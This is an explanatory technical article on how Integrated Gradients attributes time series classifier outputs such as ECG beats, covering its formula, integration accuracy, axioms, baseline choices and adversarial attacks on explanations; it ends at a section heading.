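# Integrated Gradients for Time Series Classifiers and Its Sensitivity to Adversarial Input Changes

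## What is being explained, and what counts as an adversarial change?

Integrated Gradients explains a single output of a machine learning model by giving each input value a number for how much it contributed to that output. It is mainly used with deep neural networks, which have so many learned parameters that even their developers cannot tell from them why an input led to a particular result. Researchers also apply it to time series such as heart traces, brain recordings and motion-sensor readings, where a model sorts a stretch of measurements into a class and a doctor or engineer wants to know which moments decided the outcome. Experiments on images showed in 2017 that a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the input can greatly alter such explanations, and more recent work has applied the same test to time series.

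### A heartbeat as a table of numbers

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, written here as a table x with T rows, one per time step, and D columns, one per channel. A channel is one measured variable, such as one sensor or one lead of an electrocardiogram (ECG). The value of channel d at time step t is x(t, d). A time series classifier is a function F that takes the whole table and returns one number for each possible class.

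One example of an input is a single heartbeat from an ECG. PhysioNet's *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database* holds half-hour ECG recordings from 47 people, with 360 samples per second on each of two channels. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 92,511 labelled beats from these recordings, each a one-channel window of 360 time steps, or one second. So T is 360, D is 1, and the classifier receives 360 voltages. The most conspicuous part of the trace is the QRS complex, the sharp spike that goes with the contraction of the heart's large lower chambers. In an adult it normally lasts 80 to 100 milliseconds, or about 29 to 36 of the 360 time steps.

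The labels in this example are normal, left bundle branch block and right bundle branch block. The last two are faults in how the electrical signal spreads through the heart's lower chambers. Doctors recognise both faults mainly from the QRS complex, so Wang and colleagues treat the QRS interval as the region that a good explanation should highlight for beats with either fault. They mark no region for normal beats.

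A neural network first computes a class score for each label, which can be any real number. The softmax function is usually used to turn these scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Scores of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 for the three labels become probabilities of 0.786, 0.175 and 0.039. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, here "normal".

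Definitions differ on whether F(x) is a class score or a probability. Wang and colleagues allow either, while Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, a paper on adapting Integrated Gradients to time series, use probabilities that sum to 1. The choice affects the explanation, because explaining the probability of a confidently classified beat means dividing up a quantity that barely changes near that beat. At a probability of 0.99, adding 0.1 to the class score raises the probability by only about 0.001.

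### Gradients and attribution maps

The gradient of F with respect to one input value is the rate at which the output changes when that value changes and all the others stay fixed. For example, if the gradient of the predicted class's probability at time step 150 is 0.4 per millivolt, raising the voltage at that step by 0.01 millivolts raises the probability by about 0.004. If the gradient were negative, the probability would fall. Gradients are local, meaning that they describe very small changes around the current input. In a neural network, they can be quite different a short distance away.

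Each cell of the table has its own gradient, so the gradients already provide a crude explanation, which Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, present as the simplest one. A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to an input value, which can differ from how much that value contributes to the output. For example, suppose a model outputs 2a + 5b, with a = 1 and b = 0. The gradient is larger for b (5) than for a (2), but a contributes the whole output of 2 and b contributes nothing. An attribution is a number that measures contribution, and Baniecki and Biecek describe the ideal as a set of attributions that add up to the model's output. In this example, the attributions are weight times value, 2 for a and 0 for b. A neural network has no fixed weight for each input value, so Integrated Gradients averages gradients along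 a path from a reference input, called the baseline, to the real input.

The attributions for one input, arranged in the same T by D shape, form an attribution map. For the heartbeat, the map is a column of 360 numbers, which software usually draws as a coloured band under the trace. An explainer is any method that produces such a map. The map is always computed for one chosen class, normally the predicted one. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026) illustrates this with a photograph of a dog and a cat. For the same photograph and model, an explainer highlights the dog for the class "labrador" and the cat for the class "tabby cat".

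Attributions can be signed or unsigned. Jang and colleagues define a signed map as one in which a positive number means the input value raised the probability of the chosen class, a negative number means it lowered that probability, and the absolute size is the strength of the effect. An unsigned map gives only the strength. Integrated Gradients produces signed attributions, whereas many explainers built specifically for time series produce unsigned ones.

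Suppose three time steps of a beat have attributions of +0.30, −0.20 and +0.05. The step with −0.20 ranks second by strength but last by support for the predicted class, because it counted against that class. A doctor who wants the evidence for an alarm needs the signs, and Jang and colleagues argue that users typically want this kind of evidence. Taking absolute values turns a signed map into an unsigned one, from which the signs can't be recovered. A comparison between explainers therefore depends on whether the experimenters used signed or unsigned maps.

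### Small changes chosen on purpose

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen by optimisation to alter the model's prediction, its explanation or both. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a hardly perceptible change could make a network misclassify an image. They searched for the change that maximised the network's error, and the same change often fooled a second network trained on different data. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (2019) extends the definition to time series as a search for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. In one of its examples, adding faint noise to an ECG trace flips the predicted class.

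Later work more often sets a limit on the size of the change, called the perturbation budget, and looks for the most damaging change within that limit. If δ is the table of changes, so that the attacked series is x + δ, the budget ε is the largest absolute value that any entry of δ may have. This is a limit on the L-infinity norm of δ. It doesn't restrict how many values change, so an attacker may shift all 360 voltages by the full ε.

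Wang and colleagues set the budget at 0.1 times the range of each series, its highest value minus its lowest. For a heartbeat that runs from −0.4 to 1.1 millivolts, the range is 1.5 millivolts, so each voltage can change by up to 0.15 millivolts in either direction. The original recordings have 11-bit resolution over 10 millivolts, or about 0.005 millivolts per level, so the budget is about 30 levels.

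The budget is meant to guarantee that the true class has not changed, since a classifier's output should change if the heartbeat really has become abnormal. A tenth of the range does not fully guarantee this for an ECG. Cardiologists regard a rise of 0.1 millivolts in the normally flat stretch after the QRS complex as significant, and a budget of 0.15 millivolts is enough to add such a rise. Changes of the same size scattered over the trace as jitter could pass for a noisy electrode. The budget allows both because it limits each value separately, regardless of the shape the changes form together.

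When a series has several channels, the formula of Wang and colleagues still uses one range for the whole table. If one channel spans 2 units and another only 0.1, the budget of about 0.2 is twice the second channel's span, unless the channels are first put on a common scale.

How changes are chosen can matter more than how large they are. Suppose that moving any one of the 360 voltages by 0.15 millivolts shifts the gap between the two leading class scores by 0.01, and that these effects add up. If each voltage moves up or down at random, the effects mostly cancel and the gap typically shifts by about 0.19. If an attacker picks each direction so that all the effects reduce the leading class's advantage, the gap shifts by 3.6. In the earlier example the score for "normal" led by 1.5, so the random changes would leave the prediction alone and the chosen ones would overturn it. Real networks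 are not this linear, but the arithmetic explains why a classifier can withstand ordinary noise and still fail when an attacker makes changes of the same size.

The attacker needs gradients to choose the directions in which to change the input. A white-box attack assumes that the attacker knows the classifier and the explainer completely and can compute the gradients of both, while a black-box attacker lacks this knowledge. Full knowledge is a strong assumption for a hospital's private model, but less so for a model that anyone can download. Researchers use white-box attacks mainly as stress tests, since a system that withstands them should also withstand weaker attackers. A successful white-box attack does not show how easily an outsider could repeat it.

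The attacker must also have access to the input. Noppel describes attackers who create the input themselves, intercept it on its way to the model, or tamper with the sensor hardware. None of them changes the model. Baniecki and Biecek also describe attacks that corrupt the training data or the model, which are a separate problem.

The standard attack on predictions is projected gradient descent (PGD). It moves every value of the series up or down by a small fixed amount, in the direction that the gradient indicates will raise the classifier's error on the true class or lower its error on a class the attacker has chosen. It then moves any value outside the budget back to its edge, and repeats both steps many times. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued for using PGD as a general yardstick in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. On image classifiers, they started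 PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget around the same image. The runs ended with very similar errors, so they conjectured that other attacks relying on gradients alone would not do much better. The explanation plays no part in this form of PGD.

### Three aims of an attacker

Noppel and Wressnegger, in *SoK*, a systematic review from 2024, sort attacks by what the attacker does to the prediction and to the explanation. Three of their types matter most to a person who checks an alarm by reading its attribution map:

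| Type of attack | Predicted class | Attribution map |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | Attacker changes it | Attacker ignores it |
| Prediction-preserving | Attacker keeps it | Attacker changes it |
| Explanation-preserving | Attacker changes it | Attacker keeps it |

According to Wang and colleagues, clinicians in intensive care and ECG monitoring rely on explanations to validate alarms and decide whether to act.

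A prediction-only attack might make a classifier label a normal beat as left bundle branch block. Because the attack does not constrain the attribution map, the map may end up scattered over the trace. A doctor who expects to see the QRS complex highlighted may notice, depending on what they can compare the map with. In an experiment, researchers can compare it with the map of the clean beat. On a ward, the doctor has no clean version of the beat and has to rely on medical knowledge or on maps of the patient's earlier beats.

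A prediction-preserving attack leaves the alarm correct but makes its explanation wrong. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani and Abid, 2017) showed that images that looked the same and received the same label could have very different explanations, including those from Integrated Gradients. In the heartbeat example, the classifier would correctly report a bundle branch block while the map highlighted a flat stretch before the spike. A doctor could reasonably conclude that the model had reacted to noise and dismiss a true alarm. Accuracy checks would not catch the attack, because every prediction is still correct.

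Definitions differ in how closely the prediction must stay the same. Baniecki and Biecek require approximately equal outputs, whereas Ghorbani and Abid require only the same label. Under the looser condition, the label's probability could fall from 0.98 to 0.55, for example, and some of the change in the attribution map may then correctly reflect a less certain prediction.

The explanation-preserving attack causes the most trouble for someone who uses the map to check the label. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) identifies attacks that change the label but not the explanation as relevant where people use explanations to validate decisions. In Wang and colleagues' formulation, the attacker chooses a reference explanation, which is the set of time steps and channels that the map should highlight. The attacker then looks for a series within the budget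 that the classifier assigns to the chosen wrong class and whose map is as close as possible to the reference. If the reference is the QRS complex, the doctor sees an alarm for bundle branch block and a map that highlights the region where a real block would show. If the attacker instead picks a region that the original map did not highlight, both the label and the map change, which Noppel and Wressnegger call a dual attack.

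An unchanged map does not by itself prove that the explainer has failed, because the attacker may have altered the QRS complex and the classifier may have based its wrong answer on it, in which case the map is accurate. A changed map is not always a sign of a problem either. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that the explanation has to be allowed to change when the predicted class changes, since it then concerns a different class. The attack does undermine the inference from a plausible map to a correct prediction.

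All of this assumes that someone looks at the map. An attacker can also make an abnormal recording appear normal. Wang and colleagues test this on brain recordings, with an attack that tries to make the classifier label seizures as non-seizures. If staff read explanations only when an alarm sounds, and the attack suppresses the alarm, nobody will look at the map.

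## How does Integrated Gradients give each time step a score?

Because gradients are local, they can be close to zero for a value that decided the prediction. This happens when the output has levelled off, or saturated. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, partly to solve this problem. Their example is f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), where max(0, ·) is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a standard component of neural networks. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so an explanation that relies on it gives x a score of 0, even though the output would be 0 instead of 1 if x were 0.

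This often happens with confident classifiers. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) gradually turned a plain grey image into a photograph of a harvester and recorded an image classifier's class score along the way. Almost all of the increase came in the first third of the transition, so the gradient at the finished photograph is taken where the score barely changes.

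Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along the whole path from the baseline to the input. In the one-input example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the full change in the output.

### The formula and its computation

Let x be the time series, x′ the baseline and F the output for the chosen class. The attribution of channel d at time step t is

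IG(t, d) = [x(t, d) − x′(t, d)] × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x(t, d) dα

Here α is the fraction of the way from the baseline (α = 0) to the real series (α = 1), and the integral is the average gradient along the straight line between them. Jang and colleagues describe an all-zero baseline as the typical choice for time series. With this baseline, the formula simplifies because every intermediate series is the real one multiplied by α.

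For an ordinary neural network the integral has no usable exact solution, so software approximates it with a sum:

1. Choose the class to explain and a baseline with the same T by D shape as the input.
2. Choose a number of integration steps, m, and build m intermediate series. The k-th one lies k/m of the way from the baseline to the input.
3. Run the classifier on each intermediate series and compute the gradient of the chosen output with respect to every cell of the table.
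4. Average the m gradients in each cell.
5. Multiply each average by the difference between the input and the baseline in that cell.

For the one-second heartbeat with a zero baseline and m = 50, the intermediate series are the same beat scaled to 2%, 4% and so on up to 100% of its amplitude. One backward pass per series gives the gradients for all 360 voltages, so the whole map takes 50 passes. A longer heartbeat series makes each pass slower but does not require more passes. The classifier needs no changes or retraining.

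### A series with three time steps

Suppose a one-channel series has the values x1 = 1, x2 = 2 and x3 = 0.5, and the model computes F = x1·x2 + x3. The output is 2.5 for this series and 0 for an all-zero baseline. The gradients with respect to x1, x2 and x3 are x2, x1 and 1. At fraction α of the path, the series is (α, 2α, 0.5α), so the gradients are 2α, α and 1. Since α averages 0.5 over the path, the average gradients are 1, 0.5 and 1.

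| | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | |
| Gradient at the input | 2 | 1 | 1 | |
| Average gradient along the path | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

A common shortcut is to multiply each value by its gradient at the input, but this counts the product x1·x2 twice. Each factor's gradient is calculated with the other factor at its full value, so each factor's score includes the whole product, 2. Integrated Gradients uses gradients along a path where both factors grow together, so their scores share the product.

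x1 and x2 share the output equally, even though x2 is twice as large as x1. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows more generally that when a function is a product of powers of the inputs' distances from the baseline, Integrated Gradients divides the output in proportion to the exponents. For x1¹⁰⁰·x2 and a zero baseline, x1 gets 100/101 of the output and x2 gets 1/101. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, would give each of them half. It switches the inputs from baseline to real value one at a time and averages the change in output from switching each input over all possible orders.

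An attribution also differs from the effect of deleting a value. Setting x1 to zero in the three-step series lowers the output by 2, from 2.5 to 0.5, although x1 has an attribution of only 1. The drop is larger than the attribution because x2 has no effect without x1. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not reveal such interactions between inputs.

### How many integration steps are enough?

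The sum in step 4 is an approximation. In the three-step series, the average of k/m is slightly above 0.5, so the method overestimates the attributions of x1 and x2. With m = 10, they are 1.1 each and the total is 2.7 instead of 2.5. With m = 50, the total is 2.54. With m = 1, the only point is the input itself, so the result is gradient times input and the total is 4.5.

The size of the error depends on the model as well as on m. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate upper limit on the error for sums of this kind. The limit is half the sum, over all integration steps, of the step's squared width times the rate at which the gradient changes there. With equal widths, doubling m roughly halves the limit. A model whose gradient changes sharply along the path needs more integration steps, and the paper proposes placing the points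 to minimize this limit.

The number of integration steps needed varies widely between models. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the error within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) reports that the language models Falcon, Llama and Mistral needed about 500 steps, and it used 1,000 for Qwen. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for inspecting weather models, recovered 99.42% of the change in one temperature prediction with only 4 steps. The share recovered with 4 steps varied a good deal between predictions, however, and the paper suggests 8 for users with a graphics processor. The number of steps therefore needs to be checked for each time series classifier.

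The usual check relies on completeness, the property that the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to compare the computed sum with F(x) − F(x′) and increase m if they differ too much. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* that this gap is exactly the numerical error in the sum.

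However, the total can be right even when the individual attributions are wrong. For example, let F = x1² − x2² at the point (1, 1) with a zero baseline. The exact attributions are +1 and −1. With 10 integration steps the method returns +1.1 and −1.1, and with 1 step it returns +2 and −2. The total is 0 each time, which is correct, so the check finds no error.

A better test is to double the number of points and see whether the individual attributions change. *Hypothesis Generation and Semantic Attribution in Inverse Perturbation Modeling* (2026), which works with biological models, calls the total "cancellation-sensitive" for this reason. It compares 16 points with 32, then continues to 64 or 128 if necessary, until the absolute changes sum to at most about 0.1% of the summed absolute attributions. *GNN-VIEW* similarly computes the correlation between the attributions at m and 2m integration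 steps. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) divides an image model's output among routes through the network and uses the values at 512 integration steps as its reference. At 64 steps, the errors in individual contributions were at most a hundredth of a typical contribution.

The accuracy also depends on where the points lie. *Hypothesis Generation and Semantic Attribution in Inverse Perturbation Modeling* uses Gauss-Legendre integration, which sets the positions and weights of m points so that they give the exact integral of any polynomial up to degree 2m − 1. In the three-step series, the gradients change linearly with α, so a single point at α = 0.5 gives the exact attributions.

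Feng and colleagues applied this fact by building graph neural networks, which process data as linked nodes, entirely from polynomial operations. For a network with four blocks, eight points are enough to make the attributions exact apart from rounding. The network's accuracy stayed within one percentage point of a standard network's on all five datasets. The guarantee of exactness does not cover networks with ReLUs or softmax outputs, which include most existing classifiers. The practical gain was mainly speed, because ordinary numerical integration on the same polynomial networks did almost equally well in tests that masked the highest-ranked nodes.

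### Class score or probability?

Sundararajan and colleagues define F as a function with outputs between 0 and 1, such as a probability, while Miglani and colleagues and Feng and colleagues explain class scores. This choice can change the attributions. Suppose a voltage lowers the score for left bundle branch block and leaves the score for "normal" unchanged. This raises the probability of "normal", so the voltage can get a positive attribution if F is that probability, but its attribution is zero if F is the score for "normal".

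*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) recommends applying Integrated Gradients to probabilities rather than class scores. Its main argument is that adding the same amount to every class score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. For example, two heartbeat classifiers could be identical except that one adds the voltage at time step 20 to all three class scores. They would give the same probabilities for every beat, but Integrated Gradients applied to a class score would give time step 20 a different score in each classifier. Explaining the difference between two class scores would also avoid this problem, because the added amount cancels.

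Lerma and Lucas argue that saturation, the usual objection to using probabilities, matters less for Integrated Gradients because the path also passes through inputs where the probability has not yet levelled off.

Experiments on images have given mixed results. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tests whether explainers can find a trigger that the experimenters planted in the input. Methods that integrate gradients found the trigger better when they explained class scores.

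Miglani and colleagues, however, found that saturation also affects class scores. They divided the path at the point where the class score had made 90% of its total rise. In three image networks, this point came on average 28% to 49% of the way along the path. The attributions from the rest of the path were 1.7 to 2.5 times as large overall as those from the first part, measured by the square root of the sum of their squares, even though only 10% of the rise occurred there. Gradients can be large where the score is flat if the effects of the different inputs cancel as they all move along the path together. Integrated Gradients includes the informative early part of the path that a plain gradient misses, but the flat part can still dominate the result.

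Using probabilities instead of class scores can reduce this effect. Softmax multiplies the gradient of the class score by p(1 − p), where p is the probability of that class, and adds terms for the other classes. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so it shrinks the gradients near the end of the path when the prediction is very confident. Miglani and colleagues caution that using probabilities does not help with saturation in general, because a class score can level off while p is still moderate. None of these experiments used time series classifiers, so it is unclear whether scores or probabilities work better for them. Two attribution maps can be compared fairly only if both are computed for the same kind of output.

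### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues doubted that experiments alone could identify a good explainer. If deleting the highest-ranked pixels barely changes the output, the explainer may be wrong, the model may behave oddly, or the damaged image may be unlike anything in the training data. They therefore began with axioms, properties that any explainer should have, and looked for a method that satisfies them.

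Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single value and their outputs differ, that value gets a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient violates this requirement in the ReLU example. Sensitivity also requires that a value that never affects the output gets zero attribution.

Implementation invariance requires identical attributions for any two networks that give the same output for every input, however different their internal structure. Gradients have this property because they depend only on the function that the network computes. Two earlier explainers, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, lack it because they pass finite differences back through the layers instead of gradients, and the result can depend on how the network divides up the calculation. Whether two networks are equivalent also depends on what counts as the output. The two heartbeat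 classifiers with equal probabilities are equivalent if the output is the probability, but not if it is the class score.

Completeness holds because the attributions divide the total change in output among the cells. When α increases by a tiny amount, every value of the series moves a little towards its final value. The output changes by the sum of each gradient times the corresponding movement. Adding these changes over the whole path gives F(x) − F(x′), and each cell's attribution is the sum of its own terms.

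The argument needs the gradients to exist along almost all of the path. Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that the original proof assumed too little here, and give a version that covers common networks. The condition fails when the path runs along a kink. For max(x1, x2) with a zero baseline and x1 = x2, the two values are tied at every point of the path, and neither gradient exists. Such ties can occur in flat stretches of a time series if the network takes maximums over neighbouring time steps. Software then follows a convention, such as giving one of the tied values the whole gradient.

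Linearity means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. For example, if a hospital averages the probabilities from two heartbeat classifiers, the combined model's attribution map for a class is the average of the two classifiers' maps for that class. Two inputs are symmetric if swapping them never changes the model's output, as with x1 and x2 in x1·x2 + x3. Symmetry requires such inputs to get the same attribution when they have the same value and the same baseline.

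### What the uniqueness argument proves

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies all these axioms. They considered path methods, which integrate gradients along any path from baseline to input, straight or curved. Citing Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem on cost sharing, they stated that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and the rule that irrelevant inputs get a score of zero. They added that the straight line, which Integrated Gradients uses, is the only path that preserves symmetry.

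Later mathematicians found gaps in both statements. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that Friedman's theorem does not carry over to neural networks. The theorem assumes that extra demand never lowers the total cost and that nobody pays a negative share, whereas a higher voltage can lower a classifier's output. Without those assumptions, the axioms also allow paths on which a value moves away from its target and back. The paper repairs the result by adding an axiom that no attribution may be negative if the output never falls as the values move from the baseline towards the input. The axioms then leave only methods that average over paths without such reversals, which is still a large family.

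The symmetry axiom does not narrow the family down to the straight line either. Lerma and Lucas note that it applies only when two inputs have the same value and the same baseline, so a method can follow a straight line in those cases and a curve in all others. They call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line, but it disproves the claim that the straight line is unique.

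Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close this gap by adding another axiom, affine scale invariance. Under this axiom, converting an input and its baseline from millivolts to microvolts, for example, must not change the attributions. Among methods that use a single path without reversals, Integrated Gradients is the only one that satisfies both this axiom and symmetry.

The restriction to a single path matters because the Shapley value is also symmetric but averages over many paths. The two methods can give very different attributions. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients attributes 1 to x1 and 0 to x2, because x1 is the smaller value all along the path. The Shapley value attributes one half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective". Their practical objection to the Shapley value is that it takes too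 much computation, since even a heartbeat with 360 voltages has far too many possible orders to try them all.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove uniqueness from other sets of axioms, without assuming a path, but those sets include requirements that are easier to dispute. One of them, proportionality, requires that if a model depends only on the sum of its inputs and the baseline is zero, each input gets credit in proportion to its value. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this seems more natural for dividing money than for explaining a neural network, and they think it unlikely that a single best attribution method exists.

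The uniqueness results therefore show only that anyone who accepts a particular set of axioms must accept the formula. They do not determine the baseline, which the user must choose. They also do not limit how much the attributions can change when the input changes slightly, so they offer no protection against adversarial perturbations.

### Adding up channels and time windows

A map with one number for every time step of every channel can be hard to read, so users often add attributions together. Sundararajan and colleagues sum over the colour channels of an image to get one number per pixel. For time series, *Time Interpret* (Enguehard, 2023) presents a software library with a variant of Integrated Gradients that sums over the channels at each time step and then rescales the results. Summing over separate groups preserves completeness because each attribution is still counted exactly once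 in the total. Rescaling does not preserve completeness, and it makes the sizes of attributions hard to compare between series.

Opposite signs can make such sums misleading. Suppose the attributions at one time step of a two-lead ECG are +0.40 and −0.38. They sum to +0.02, so the time step seems hardly to matter, even though the two leads provided strong and conflicting evidence. Adding absolute values gives 0.78, which shows the strength of the evidence but hides the conflict, and the scores no longer add up to the total that completeness requires. Reporting the positive and negative sums separately shows both the strength and the conflict.

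Positive and negative attributions can also cancel when they are summed over a time window. Sundararajan and colleagues describe an image example from a network that grades diabetic eye disease, in which the edges of retinal lesions had positive attributions and the interiors had negative ones, so a sum over a whole lesion would partly cancel. In a heartbeat, the flanks of the QRS complex might total +0.50 and its peak −0.45, leaving +0.05 for the whole complex. A flat stretch of ten time steps with +0.01 each would total +0.10 and rank above it. Longer windows also accumulate larger totals because they contain more time steps, so a ranking of windows depends on where the user draws their boundaries.

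## What do the baseline and the path do to a time series?

Integrated Gradients divides the difference in output between the baseline and the real series among the inputs, so the choice of baseline determines what the map explains. In the earlier three-step example, F = x1·x2 + x3 at (1, 2, 0.5), a zero baseline gave attributions of 1, 1 and 0.5. If each value is usually about 1, a user might choose (1, 1, 1) as the baseline instead. The model outputs 2 there and 2.5 at the real series, so the attributions now sum to 0.5. x1 equals its baseline value and gets 0. x2 rises from 1 to 2 while x1 stays at 1, so its gradient is 1 along the whole path and its attribution is 1. x3 falls from 1 to 0.5 and gets −0.5.

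Both maps are correct. x3 raises the output by 0.5 compared with zero and lowers it by 0.5 compared with a typical value. A reader who doesn't know the baseline can't tell which comparison a map shows. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of explainers that split an output among the input values, argues that studies should report such choices with the map.

### What a baseline of zero means

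Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and for which the model's output is close to zero. An output near zero is not enough by itself. A tiny adversarial change to a photograph of a microscope can produce an image that scores zero for "elephant". Using that image as the baseline could introduce artefacts of the adversarial change into the attributions.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives a technical reason for choosing a zero baseline. If a network adds no constants in its layers and its nonlinear functions pass through the origin, an all-zero input gives every class a score of zero. Other networks often come close, so the paper describes zero as a reasonable, although arbitrary, choice. This argument applies to class scores. When all three of the heartbeat classifier's scores are zero,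 softmax still gives each label a probability of 1/3. For the beat that the classifier called "normal" with a probability of 0.786, the attributions would sum to 0.786 − 0.333 = 0.453.

The meaning of a zero baseline also depends on the units. For raw blood pressure values, it means no blood pressure. Many researchers standardise each channel first, by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation. If the mean is 80 and the standard deviation is 10, zero then stands for the average pressure of 80, and a reading of 95 becomes 1.5. Integrated Gradients is unaffected by such changes of scale, so a zero baseline for the standardised signal gives the same attributions as a baseline of 80 for the raw one.

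Any value that equals its baseline gets an attribution of exactly zero, because the formula multiplies by the difference between the two. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) describes the effect in images, where maps with a black baseline mostly fail to highlight dark objects. A zero baseline causes the same problem in an ECG, where the flat stretches are near 0 millivolts. A doctor may base a diagnosis on a missing P wave, the small bump before the QRS complex. A classifier may do the same, but the flat stretch where the wave should be gets almost no attribution.

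### A resting heartbeat as the baseline

In *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) reject the zero baseline for ECGs because no physiological condition makes every sample zero. A nearly flat trace occurs in cardiac arrest or when an electrode comes loose, but neither is a neutral point of comparison. Cardiologists look for deviations from a normal trace, so Getnet and colleagues use an ECG recorded at rest as the baseline. A missing P wave then differs from the baseline, so it can get an attribution. In their test on a network that recognises physical activity from an ECG, the highest attributions fell on the P wave and the T wave, which follows the QRS complex.

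The two recordings have to be aligned. If the spike of the resting beat falls on a flat stretch of the other recording, the difference is large at a time step where neither trace is unusual. To prevent this, the method shifts the resting segment circularly, so values pushed off one end return at the other. It tries every shift within one heartbeat, multiplies the two traces step by step, adds up the products and picks the shift with the largest absolute sum. The heart beats faster during exercise than at rest, and shifting does not change the length of the beats, so the waves still drift out of alignment in a window with several beats.

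A resting baseline also works better for some classes than others. If both the input and the baseline are normal beats, the model gives both a high probability of "normal", and by completeness the attributions must sum to the difference between those probabilities, which is almost zero. The map then mostly shows small differences between two healthy beats.

*CardioLoom* (2026), a general-purpose ECG model, still uses an all-zero trace as the baseline and attributes the difference between the positive-class and negative-class scores. It approximates the integral with 128 Gauss-Legendre points and discards examples in which the sum of the attributions differs from the change in output by more than 15%. Since completeness holds for every baseline, this check can detect numerical errors but not an unsuitable baseline.

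### Mean and sampled baselines

Another way to get a baseline is to average many real inputs. *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (2024) does this for a particle physics classifier that separates rare signal events from background events. It averages the background events so that the attributions show what distinguishes a signal event from them. The equivalent for heartbeats would be the average normal beat. The beats need to be aligned first, because averaging misaligned spikes gives a low, wide bump unlike the spike in a real beat.

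*Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* points out that a random noise baseline is no more meaningful than zero, because noise is itself unlike anything the model has seen.

A third option is to draw several real inputs from the dataset, compute a map with each one as the baseline, and average the maps. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) uses this approach because brain activity at rest is rarely flat at zero. The amount of computation grows with the number of baselines. With 20 baselines and 50 integration steps for each, one averaged map takes 1,000 gradient computations.

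Sampled baselines can give a different result from their mean. Suppose the dataset contains only the series (0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2), whose mean is (1, 1, 1):

| Baseline | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| (2, 2, 2) | −2 | 0 | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| Average of these two maps | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The averaged map adds up to F(x) minus 3, the average output for the two baselines. With the mean baseline, the map adds up to F(x) minus 2, the output for the average series. The two outputs differ because the model multiplies x1 by x2. A sampled baseline can also belong to the class that the user wants to explain, which makes the comparison uninformative in the same way as the comparison of the two normal beats.

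In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, Šarčević and Frid (2026) tested how much the baseline matters for brain recordings. Their network distinguishes people with depression from healthy people, using two-second windows of 19 standardised channels. They compared a zero baseline with one they describe as Gaussian noise in the methods section but as specific to each person in the results section. The channel rankings were similar with both baselines.

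This agreement is reassuring about which channels (here, electrodes) matter, but it is little evidence about which moments matter. Šarčević and Frid averaged the absolute attributions over all 400 time steps of each window before ranking the channels, which hides any change in sign or timing. They also looked for patterns over time, but found that the attributions varied too much across people and repeated training runs to interpret.

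### Two objections to the straight path

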